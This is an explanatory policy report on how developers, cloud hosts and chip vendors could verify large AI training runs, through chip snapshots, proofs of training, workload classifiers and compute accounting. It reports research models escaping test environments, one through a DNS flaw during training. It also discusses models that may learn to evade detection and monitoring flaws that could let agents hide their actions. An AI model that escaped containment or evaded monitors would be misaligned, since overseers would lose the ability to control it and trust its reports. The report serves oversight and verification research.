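# Who should verify large AI training runs: developers, cloud hosts or chip vendors?

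## What is a large training run, and what does verifying one involve?

A large AI training run is a computation that uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Three kinds of company are normally involved. The developer designs and carries out the run, the cloud host operates the data centre, and the chip vendor designs and sells the AI chips together with their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. Governments that write rules for large runs, often defined by a threshold of computing power, can learn most of what they want to know only from these companies. The developer knows the most, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. Verification means producing evidence about a run that someone who does not trust the developer can accept.

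### From data to weights

A language model starts with random weights. During pretraining, the developer's code feeds the model text split into tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A run repeats this adjustment thousands or millions of times, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring training through the chips it runs on.

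No single chip can hold a model of this size, so engineers split it across thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. One slow link can delay the whole step, according to an engineering post by NVIDIA, the dominant chip vendor, so the chips for a run tend to be close together. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), large runs usually occupy one data centre or a few, though some developers may soon be able to spread a run much more widely, for instance over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each instead of one site with 100,000.

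Pretraining yields a model that is good at continuing text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. This phase is now common enough that MLCommons, which runs the industry's standard speed tests, has added a reinforcement learning task to its suite, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The test uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. Chips spend much of this phase generating text, as they do when serving paying customers (known as inference), so the workload changes during a run. The term "training run" covers both phases, up to the final weights, as well as any later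 run that trains existing weights further.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of computing for AI, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. "Largest known" here means the largest that outsiders could estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest runs of 2026 would pass 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is an extrapolation. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth since 2018. More and better chips would have to supply most of the rest.

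A recent demonstration gives a feel for the numbers. The Russian trade site ixbt.com describes, in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), how 12,288 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips together sustained 13 × 10¹⁸ operations per second while training a model with two trillion parameters. Ninety days at that speed give

13 × 10¹⁸ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 61,000 such chips for the same ninety days. The largest sites hold far more. Hardwareluxx counts 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips at Colossus 2, which xAI opened and SpaceX now runs. In January 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported xAI's claim that the site had crossed one gigawatt of power, about the peak demand of San Francisco.

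Training is only part of what a developer does with its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year before, and that roughly half of its computing in 2025 went to serving users. It also reports that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anyone verifying a particular run has to distinguish it from all this other activity.

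### One rented run, from chip sale to finished weights

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Some companies fill two or all three of the roles of developer, host and vendor, but the roles are easiest to distinguish when a different company fills each one. Suppose a developer rents 12,288 chips for ninety days from a host that bought them from a vendor.

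When a vendor sells chips, it learns the buyer's name, the delivery address and the serial number of every chip, and it keeps the cryptographic keys it uses to approve firmware. It does not learn who will rent the chips. What it can see after delivery depends on the software the buyer agrees to run, but NVIDIA will require specialist AI clouds outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets NVIDIA confirm the identity and location of chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covered a little over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, while Colossus 2 alone has half a million.

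From the rental contract, which comes next, the host learns who signs, who pays, how many chips the customer wants and for how long. The host also knows which building and racks will be used. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer on where legislators can intervene in the industry, notes that cloud hosts charge by use and so already measure chip-hours, operations and energy. This run would use 12,288 chips × 24 hours × 90 days, or about 26.5 million chip-hours.

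The developer will probably not start the main run on the first day. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, is quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describing experiments as essential before a lab commits to a long and costly pretraining run. These experiments and the opening days of the main run can look much alike to the host, which sees busy chips under one customer's name in both cases. The developer can tell them apart from its own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a mock-up of such a log, in which one entry lists an engineer's user name, the chip type, 96,000 chip-hours, the name of the model, the training script and the data mix.

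During the run, the developer's engineers, who know the code and the data, watch the error fall, save copies of the weights at intervals and test some of those copies. The host sees power draw, network traffic and failed chips, but developers treat their training methods as trade secrets and have good reason to keep the host from reading them. The vendor sees only what its monitoring tool reports, which may be nothing. After the reinforcement learning, the developer holds the final weights, a file that it can copy to other machines, and the host's role ends when it bills the developer.

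The host and the developer can each calculate this run's total compute. The host can use the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The developer can use the model and the data, since pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. If the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token and reads 42 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 4.2 × 10¹³, again about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Comparing the two companies' records can therefore expose a false declaration of compute. Usually, only the developer has a record of what the training data contains.

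### What a regulator might want verified

The facts worth checking are those that bear on risk. Applied to the example run, the main ones look like this.

| Property | A claim of this kind about the example run |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The company that signed the contract trains the model for itself and not for a hidden client |
| Where the chips are | All 12,288 chips stood in the named data centre for the ninety days |
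| Total compute | Pretraining and reinforcement learning together took no more than the declared FLOP |
| Kind of workload | The chips trained a model; they were not serving users or simulating weather |
| Training data | The data held no prohibited biological sequences |
| Tests during training | The developer tested the model for dangerous abilities at each agreed interval of compute |
| Containment of the model | No copy of the weights left the agreed machines |
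| No undeclared runs | The developer trained no other large model on these chips or elsewhere |

Most of these recur across the technical literature, with small differences. Shavit includes the settings of the run, such as the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, and rules that combine several properties. For example, a model with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code might have to stay below a certain benchmark score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what parties can verify now or soon, including the amount of compute, its location, the origin of training data and compliance with safety protocols. It offers much less hope of verifying a model's inner workings, which even developers cannot reliably read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design for a secure processor beside the AI chip that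 could also support proof that certain operations did not happen.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: whether the declared run happened as the developer declared it, whether it has the required properties, whether the known data centres did any large piece of undeclared work, and whether anyone has a hidden stock of chips. The developer's own files can help with the first two. The last two are harder because they require evidence that something did not happen, and an honest file about one run is no evidence about another run that someone left out. A cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught, so the chance of catching one is roughly that of the weakest check. If three of the checks would each expose a violation nine times in ten and the fourth only one time in five, the system catches about one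 cheat in five.

The last two checks have a wide scope. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so checks limited to them would leave the rest unexamined. Inspecting the building doesn't help much either because, as Shavit points out, a beneficial run and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

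Verification is different from evaluation. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. Verifying that evaluation means showing that the developer ran the test on these weights, not on a less dangerous copy, and reported the true score. Baker and colleagues note that someone with a perfect set of tests might still be unable to run them confidentially, or might not know about a hidden model that needs testing. Conversely, a regulator may have solid proof that a run stayed under a compute limit without knowing whether the limit prevents any harm.

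Liability for harm, which determines who pays after a model has injured someone, is also separate from verification. A developer can pass every check and still owe damages later, and a host that skips a required check has failed in its duty even if the model injures no one.

### Who does the check, and who answers for it

A duty to verify has four parts: doing the check, paying for it, answering for its accuracy and acting on the result. A legislator need not give all four to one company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud hosts would verify the notification before granting access to the chips. The host would both do the check and act on it, by granting or refusing access. The scheme would still need a rule about who is responsible when a false notification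 passes the check.

Other arrangements divide the duty differently. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their compute between research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. In nuclear control, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks for violations and refers apparent ones to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues borrow this separation of verification from enforcement. Who pays is the hardest part to determine, because a host can add the cost of a check to the rent and a vendor can add it to the price of a chip. A rule that bills one company may therefore leave another with much of the expense.

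The company with primary responsibility must answer for a required check that is missing or wrong, even if an auditor does the work and a customer pays for it. Somebody has to hold that responsibility because otherwise, when a violation is found on rented chips, the host can blame the customer and the customer can say that the host never asked. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could settle such disputes, because a host can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does. If the host had a duty to report the violation and didn't, that failure would count against it.

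Whether a company can carry such a burden depends a good deal on whether the duty is local, meaning that the company can fulfil it with information and controls it already has. A rule that hosts must report any customer who uses more than 20 million chip-hours in a quarter is local, because hosts already meter usage for billing. A rule that hosts must certify the training data is not local, because the host would have to get the data from the developer or read files it has promised not to read. It would then be vouching for evidence that another company selected.

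The existing literature only partly answers the question of who should bear responsibility. Baker and colleagues examine how verification could work but expressly set aside which organisations should carry it out. Curl and Rozenshtein consider the industry actor by actor but advocate no particular policy. They do offer a starting point from accident law, that responsibility should go to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and they add that people will disagree about who that is and about who ought to have prevented the harm. Better measurement of costs could narrow the first disagreement, but the second is about whether it is fair for a company to carry a burden because it created the risk, profits from it or can afford to, even when another company could do the job for less.

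The question is whether the developer, the cloud host or the chip vendor should have primary responsibility for verifying a large training run, and whether lowest cost or fairness should decide. The answer may depend on the property being verified. For example, two companies can measure total compute, but normally only the developer sees the training data. If the answer does vary, legislators would have to choose between making one company responsible for everything and dividing the duty, which can cost more and assign some checks to companies with less direct access to the evidence.

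## What can a developer prove about its own training run?

The developer writes the training code, assembles the data, runs the tests and logs any problems, so nearly all the evidence about a run comes from the company under scrutiny. Outsiders often cannot check it. OpenAI, for example, has published figures on how well its successive models predict text, and has suggested that capability limits could be based on this measure. The figures may be accurate, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that they come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Legal thresholds for training compute have the same weakness because they also depend on developers' own reports, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training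 is possible*.

A developer that breaks a rule will usually want to appear compliant. Shavit designed his 2023 verification scheme for developers that cheat only if they can keep up that appearance.

### Shavit's scheme step by step

The scheme uses the weights as a fingerprint. The code, the settings, the data and the order of the data almost entirely determine the weights that each chip holds during training. A different history would be very unlikely to produce the same weights. An inspector who has genuine weights from one chip can therefore ask the developer for a record that explains them.

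1. At random moments the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies its piece of the weights to storage and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
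2. The developer keeps a training record with the settings, the data in order and full copies of the weights at intervals. At this stage the inspector gets only hashes of the record.
3. The inspector draws chips at random from a register of owners, confirms their serial numbers, reads off the stored hashes and looks for tampering. Most attacks on a chip's security require physical damage that would be hard to hide.
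4. The developer loads the real record into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the training up to the next copy and compares the results. It can also check whether the data and settings obey the rules.
5. Governments track chips from the factory to the final owner, so that nobody can train on chips missing from the register.

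This arrangement already divides the work among several parties. The vendor has to build the security features and refuse to sign firmware that doesn't log. The chips' owner has to report sales and either admit inspectors or send chips out for inspection. The developer keeps the record. A consortium of governments monitors the chip factories, fewer than two dozen of which could make suitable chips in 2023.

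However, Shavit treats the chips' owner and the developer as one party. When a developer rents chips, the host's hardware holds the hashes and the developer holds the record needed to interpret them, so neither can satisfy an inspector alone. If a snapshot matches no record, the developer can suggest that the host tampered with the chip, and the host can reply that the record is false. Shavit makes the last holder responsible for unfinished chips that disappear on the way from the factory. He has no equivalent rule for a snapshot without a record on rented chips, so a legislator would need to supply one.

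Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to exempt some chips at first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners submit.

### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

Suppose that a forbidden run uses a share f of all the chips on the register, and that every chip from the run reveals it when inspected. One random draw misses the run with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. For 99% detection this must be no more than 0.01, which gives

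k ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f).

If the run used 1% of the chips (f = 1%), the inspector needs to sample 459 chips. The number falls to 44 if the run used 10% of the chips, and rises to about 4,600 if it used 0.1%. The total number of chips matters only because it changes the run's share. The example run of 12,288 chips would be 1% of a register of about 1.2 million chips, but only 0.12% of a register of ten million, where the inspector would need about 3,700 draws.

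Real chips would be slightly less informative, because some would have taken no snapshot during the run. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot every ten days. A chip that spends thirty days on the run then has a probability of 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%, of holding at least one, which raises the number of draws needed from 459 to 483. A snapshot taken before the run passed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, and suggests that regulators who want to catch smaller excesses set their threshold lower.

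His own estimates suggest a manageable workload for large runs. Inspectors would need to check about 6,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP among ten million chips within thirty days. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips three times as fast, they would need to check 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

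All of this depends on a complete register, since an inspector cannot sample a chip that isn't on it. Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a joint run, so that it would use only a tiny share of any one company's chips. To catch such runs, Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as a single pool, which takes many more inspections.

### Proving what went into the model

Finding a chip from the run is of little use if the developer can forge the training record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied this problem in 2023, calling it "proof of training data". Their work grew out of proof of learning, a method for settling ownership disputes. In that method, a company hands over copies of the weights saved during training as evidence that it trained the model. The checker re-runs a few stretches of training and accepts the claim if the results are close enough to the saved copies.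 Researchers later found forgeries that passed the original test.

A regulator's problem is harder still. The forger in an ownership dispute never had the real record, but a developer hiding a forbidden run does, and it might spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the run. Shavit therefore defines a good protocol as one in which the inspector's check is quick and any forgery likely to pass takes longer to produce than some very high limit. He left finding a protocol that provably meets this standard to future work.

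A developer might report a long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Rules can prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short published seed. The developer can also commit to its data and settings by logging their hash before training starts. At that point it can't know which weights the chips will capture, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this commitment to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during the run.

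Re-running part of the training is better at catching large falsifications than small ones. If a developer falsifies one segment of the record in 10,000 to hide a batch of prohibited biological sequences, 459 random re-runs have only about a 4.5% chance of including it. Chips also introduce small rounding differences, so even an honest re-run drifts from the original, and a forger may be able to hide minor changes within the tolerance the inspector allows.

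Engineers can remove the drift by making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this added 1.6 to 8.2% overhead when training a model with seven billion parameters on eight chips. Some ways of splitting a larger model are much harder to make repeatable, because the available settings cut the speed of communication between chips by 64 to 89%. Shavit gives no measured overhead for his whole scheme, but says developers would accept an extra 1% far more readily than 20%.

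### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle prove that it followed a declared procedure while keeping its data, weights and code secret, which would remove the need for a jointly trusted cluster. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe existing systems that can prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, or one step of a light form of fine-tuning in about 250 seconds. Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at roughly 500,000 times the original computation. Taken literally, that would stretch the ninety-day example run to about 123,000 years on the same chips.

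Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that avoids most of this by proving only randomly chosen steps. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model design. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results, and a device on the network hashes the messages between machines. When an auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and proves that the repeated step matches both sets of hashes.

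The network device is needed because every other hash comes from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor owns the device and installs it in the data centre. So even this proof, which is meant to let a developer prove claims about its own run, requires a device that the developer doesn't control and, for a rented run, the host's permission to install it.

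Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The cost estimate excludes producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The design covers only pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights at a time. As of late 2026, a developer can keep a careful record of a run and hash it, and researchers can re-run parts of the training of small models, but no method can yet prove to a distrustful outsider what happened in a full-scale run.

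### Alignment and containment

A perfect training record would show which steps produced the model's weights. It would still leave out much of what regulators worry about, including whether the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend, and whether it stayed inside its test environment.

OpenAI had several failures of this kind in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. The same month, a breach during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for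 two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The next escape happened during training, on 20 September, when a research model exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got out of their test environments over the summer. A completely accurate training record could still have shown none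 of these escapes.

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI would require this argument earlier, during training, when the model's behaviour may still be changing.

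The safety case would have to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They would also use copies of the model from the run to attack its own test environment, and store records of its actions where nobody can later edit them. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissenting report, and each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if a priority alert went unanswered. The senior leader in charge of the run would answer directly for the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check its contents.

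This assigns responsibility fairly clearly to the developer, and even to a named person within it. But the leaders who can veto a run all work for the company conducting it. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI itself calls safety cases an aspiration that will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases but could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. For now, the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Outsiders can test that part of the argument more easily, because a cluster's internet access depends on its cables and settings, which a cloud host may also be able to inspect.

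### What evaluators with inside access add

Tests on a finished model can mislead if the model recognises them as tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warned in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that a future model with far fewer signs of bad behaviour might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Finding out whether such a model behaves better or only hides its bad behaviour requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

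Some evaluators have now had such access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents, and that only about 75 to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. A safety case that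 relied on complete monitoring would have been wrong, and its readers could hardly have discovered the error from the document.

The terms of access limit how far the public can rely on such findings. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a summary. The company could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the cuts. OpenAI reported that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

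OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations are better in some respects. One of the four, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects what readers can judge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged.

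Anthropic has offered METR "employee-like access", but Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that this access excludes some information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. Without the exact architecture, an evaluator can't re-run part of the training. They can question staff and study incidents, but would still need something like Shavit's sealed cluster, or a working zero-knowledge proof, to confirm that the declared run produced the model.

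## What can a cloud host check without reading its customer's code?

A cloud host's evidence about a training run comes from its own contracts, meters and network equipment. The customer has little chance to alter most of this evidence, so it is a useful check on the developer's account, although it covers much less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for using it. The paper draws on six interviews with hosts about the data they already collect, and it proposes legal duties for hosts in addition to those of developers.

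"Governing Through the Cloud" describes four roles a cloud host could play for a regulator. As a securer, it protects weights and training data with guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. As a record keeper, it records who used which chips and when, which also helps investigators trace a model after an incident. As a verifier, it compares what a customer declared with what happened on the machines. As an enforcer, it refuses, slows or stops a customer's access to chips.

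Hosts already keep most of the records needed for verification because they use them for billing. Their security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic attackers if the customer is also careful, but almost certainly not a well-funded state. Hosts can easily close a customer's account, but stopping a particular model is harder because they can't tell which model is running. Heim and colleagues also want verification and enforcement kept separate. A government might order a cut-off based on intelligence the host never had, and a violation the host discovers might call for a fine or an investigation rather than a cut-off.

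Verification itself has three parts that work without the customer's code: identifying the customer, classifying the workload and totalling the compute.

### Identifying the customer

Hosts collect names, identity documents, bank details and tax numbers, and record the IP addresses and devices people use to log in. They use this information to try to establish which legal entity is renting the chips and who ultimately owns or controls it.

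Heim and colleagues consider this feasible for large customers, with strong caveats, because a customer can falsify much of the information. They give no error rate. They suggest copying banks, which apply "enhanced due diligence" to risky clients and sometimes commission intelligence reports on a client's owners. Such checks would be far too expensive to run on every customer, but few customers rent enough chips for a frontier training run. Forged documents are also getting better. By 2024, websites were advertising convincing fake IDs made with neural networks.

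A successful check establishes who controls the customer, but a properly registered company with known owners could still be training a model for somebody else.

### Classifying the workload

A cloud host can sometimes infer a customer's plans from the order alone. A customer that rents tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them for three months is probably planning a large training run. Once the chips are running, the host can also measure power use, network traffic and chip activity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load, with thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, whereas the load from serving users varies at random. During a large training run, the chips also exchange data in regular patterns and send comparatively little to the outside internet.

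Heim and colleagues suggest that a host list which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model. The host would then collect labelled examples of different workloads running on them and use these to build a workload classifier. Any customer using one of these configurations would declare its intended workload. The host would compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigate if they disagree or the result is inconclusive.

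By 2024, researchers had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a newer, more demanding test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they took nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. These readings contain no code, data or weights. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of chip and trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else. The classifier was 98.2% accurate, finding 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other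 work.

Most jobs at a host may not be training, so even a false-alarm rate of 3.1% could produce many false flags. Suppose a host applies the classifier once to each of 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs. It would flag all or nearly all of the ten and about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Repeating the test over several weeks would remove some of these errors, but a job that resembles training would probably be flagged every time. The host therefore needs the customer's declaration and a human follow-up as well as the classifier.

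Customers can also try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It was right 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. It caught between 43% and 87% of attempts that used the hardest of these. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught all of them, so a host would have to keep updating its classifier as new disguises appeared. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one, but the largest experiments used eight chips, and the example run in this report uses about 1,500 times as many.

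Who can trust these readings depends on who controls the software. In the rental arrangement that Rahman and Tajdari consider, the customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, so the host can rely on what it measures. Some customers rent bare machines and install all the software themselves. For those customers, the host would have to rely more on its network and power meters. A regulator that distrusts the host would need tamper-resistant chips or its own meter, because the host could report false readings.

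Two recent studies tested external meters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and took five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The main sign of training was the brief moment when the chip updates the model's weights, which does not happen during inference. But the study tested only one chip, and monitoring every chip in the example run this way would require 12,288 probes.

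*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a method that needs only one power meter for a whole facility. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The method follows that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, but nobody has yet confirmed this with measurements from a real facility. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

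Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that a state could easily fool many of these classifiers, perhaps by accepting training that was 20% slower. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69%, which would stretch the ninety-day example run to between 125 and 293 days. Only one of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tested defeated their detector over short periods. Over a full day they still caught 87% of the runs that used its strongest form, and in small experiments the disguise required 93 to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. These figures cover only the disguises researchers thought of, and a determined state may find ones that need less extra time or compute. But delays and compute requirements this large look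 like a serious deterrent for a company in a commercial race.

Reinforcement learning could be a weak point because it involves so much text generation. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list it among the kinds of training they tested, so their accuracy figures may not apply to this growing part of a run.

A host can avoid some of this guesswork by limiting its network. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the rest of the world. Such a pod can be used to answer users' questions in text, but it can't exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. An inspector can confirm the arrangement by checking the cables and switches. The limits might hinder legitimate work with images or video, and they would no longer help if developers learned to train over slow connections.

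### Totalling the compute

The total computation is the easiest thing for a host to measure, since its bills already record the number of chips and the hours used. Heim and colleagues consider this billing data very hard or impossible for the customer to alter. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit, because chips never run at their peak the whole time. In one of the paper's examples, training uses 34% of the chips' peak speed, so the upper limit would be almost three times the computation done. A host can make a closer estimate from the chips' own operation counters, or from data on memory traffic and power.

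A regulator may also want to know that no large run is missing from the declarations. One way to check is compute accounting, which means adding up all available chip-hours and subtracting those that somebody has explained. If too few remain for a forbidden run, the regulator can rule one out without knowing exactly what every chip did.

Suppose a host has 20,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier example run. Over ninety days, they provide 43.2 million chip-hours. One customer has declared that run, which used 26.5 million chip-hours and about 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator wants to know whether the site could also have hosted a secret run of the same size.

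| Use of the chips | Evidence | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | The developer's record, partly re-run on a trusted cluster | 26.5 |
| Serving users | Pods with connections too slow for a large run | 9.0 |
| Switched off | Power readings | 3.0 |
| Unexplained | None | 4.7 |
| **Total** | | **43.2** |

At the speed of the declared run, one chip-hour yields about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The unexplained time could therefore hold a run of

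4.7 × 10⁶ × 3.8 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is less than a fifth of the size that worries the regulator. If the legal limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the same accounts would not be good enough, and the host would have to explain about another 2.1 million chip-hours.

The method also tolerates some mistakes. Suppose the host had no network limits and used a classifier to label nine million chip-hours as serving users, and every one of those labels was wrong. The unexplained time would grow to 13.7 million chip-hours, enough for 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about half of what a second large run would need.

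The largest entry is harder to check, because the host knows that the developer used 26.5 million chip-hours but must rely on the developer's account of what they produced. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the developer claimed that a third of the operations in the example run were repeats, the host would need more evidence for about 8.8 million chip-hours, nearly twice as many as the table leaves unexplained. To check them, the host would need the developer's record and probably a partial re-run.

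A host also can't account for chips other than its own, and a developer might divide a run among several hosts. Heim and colleagues therefore want each host to record how much computing speed a customer has available, as well as the total amount of computing the customer uses.

### What would confidential computing add?

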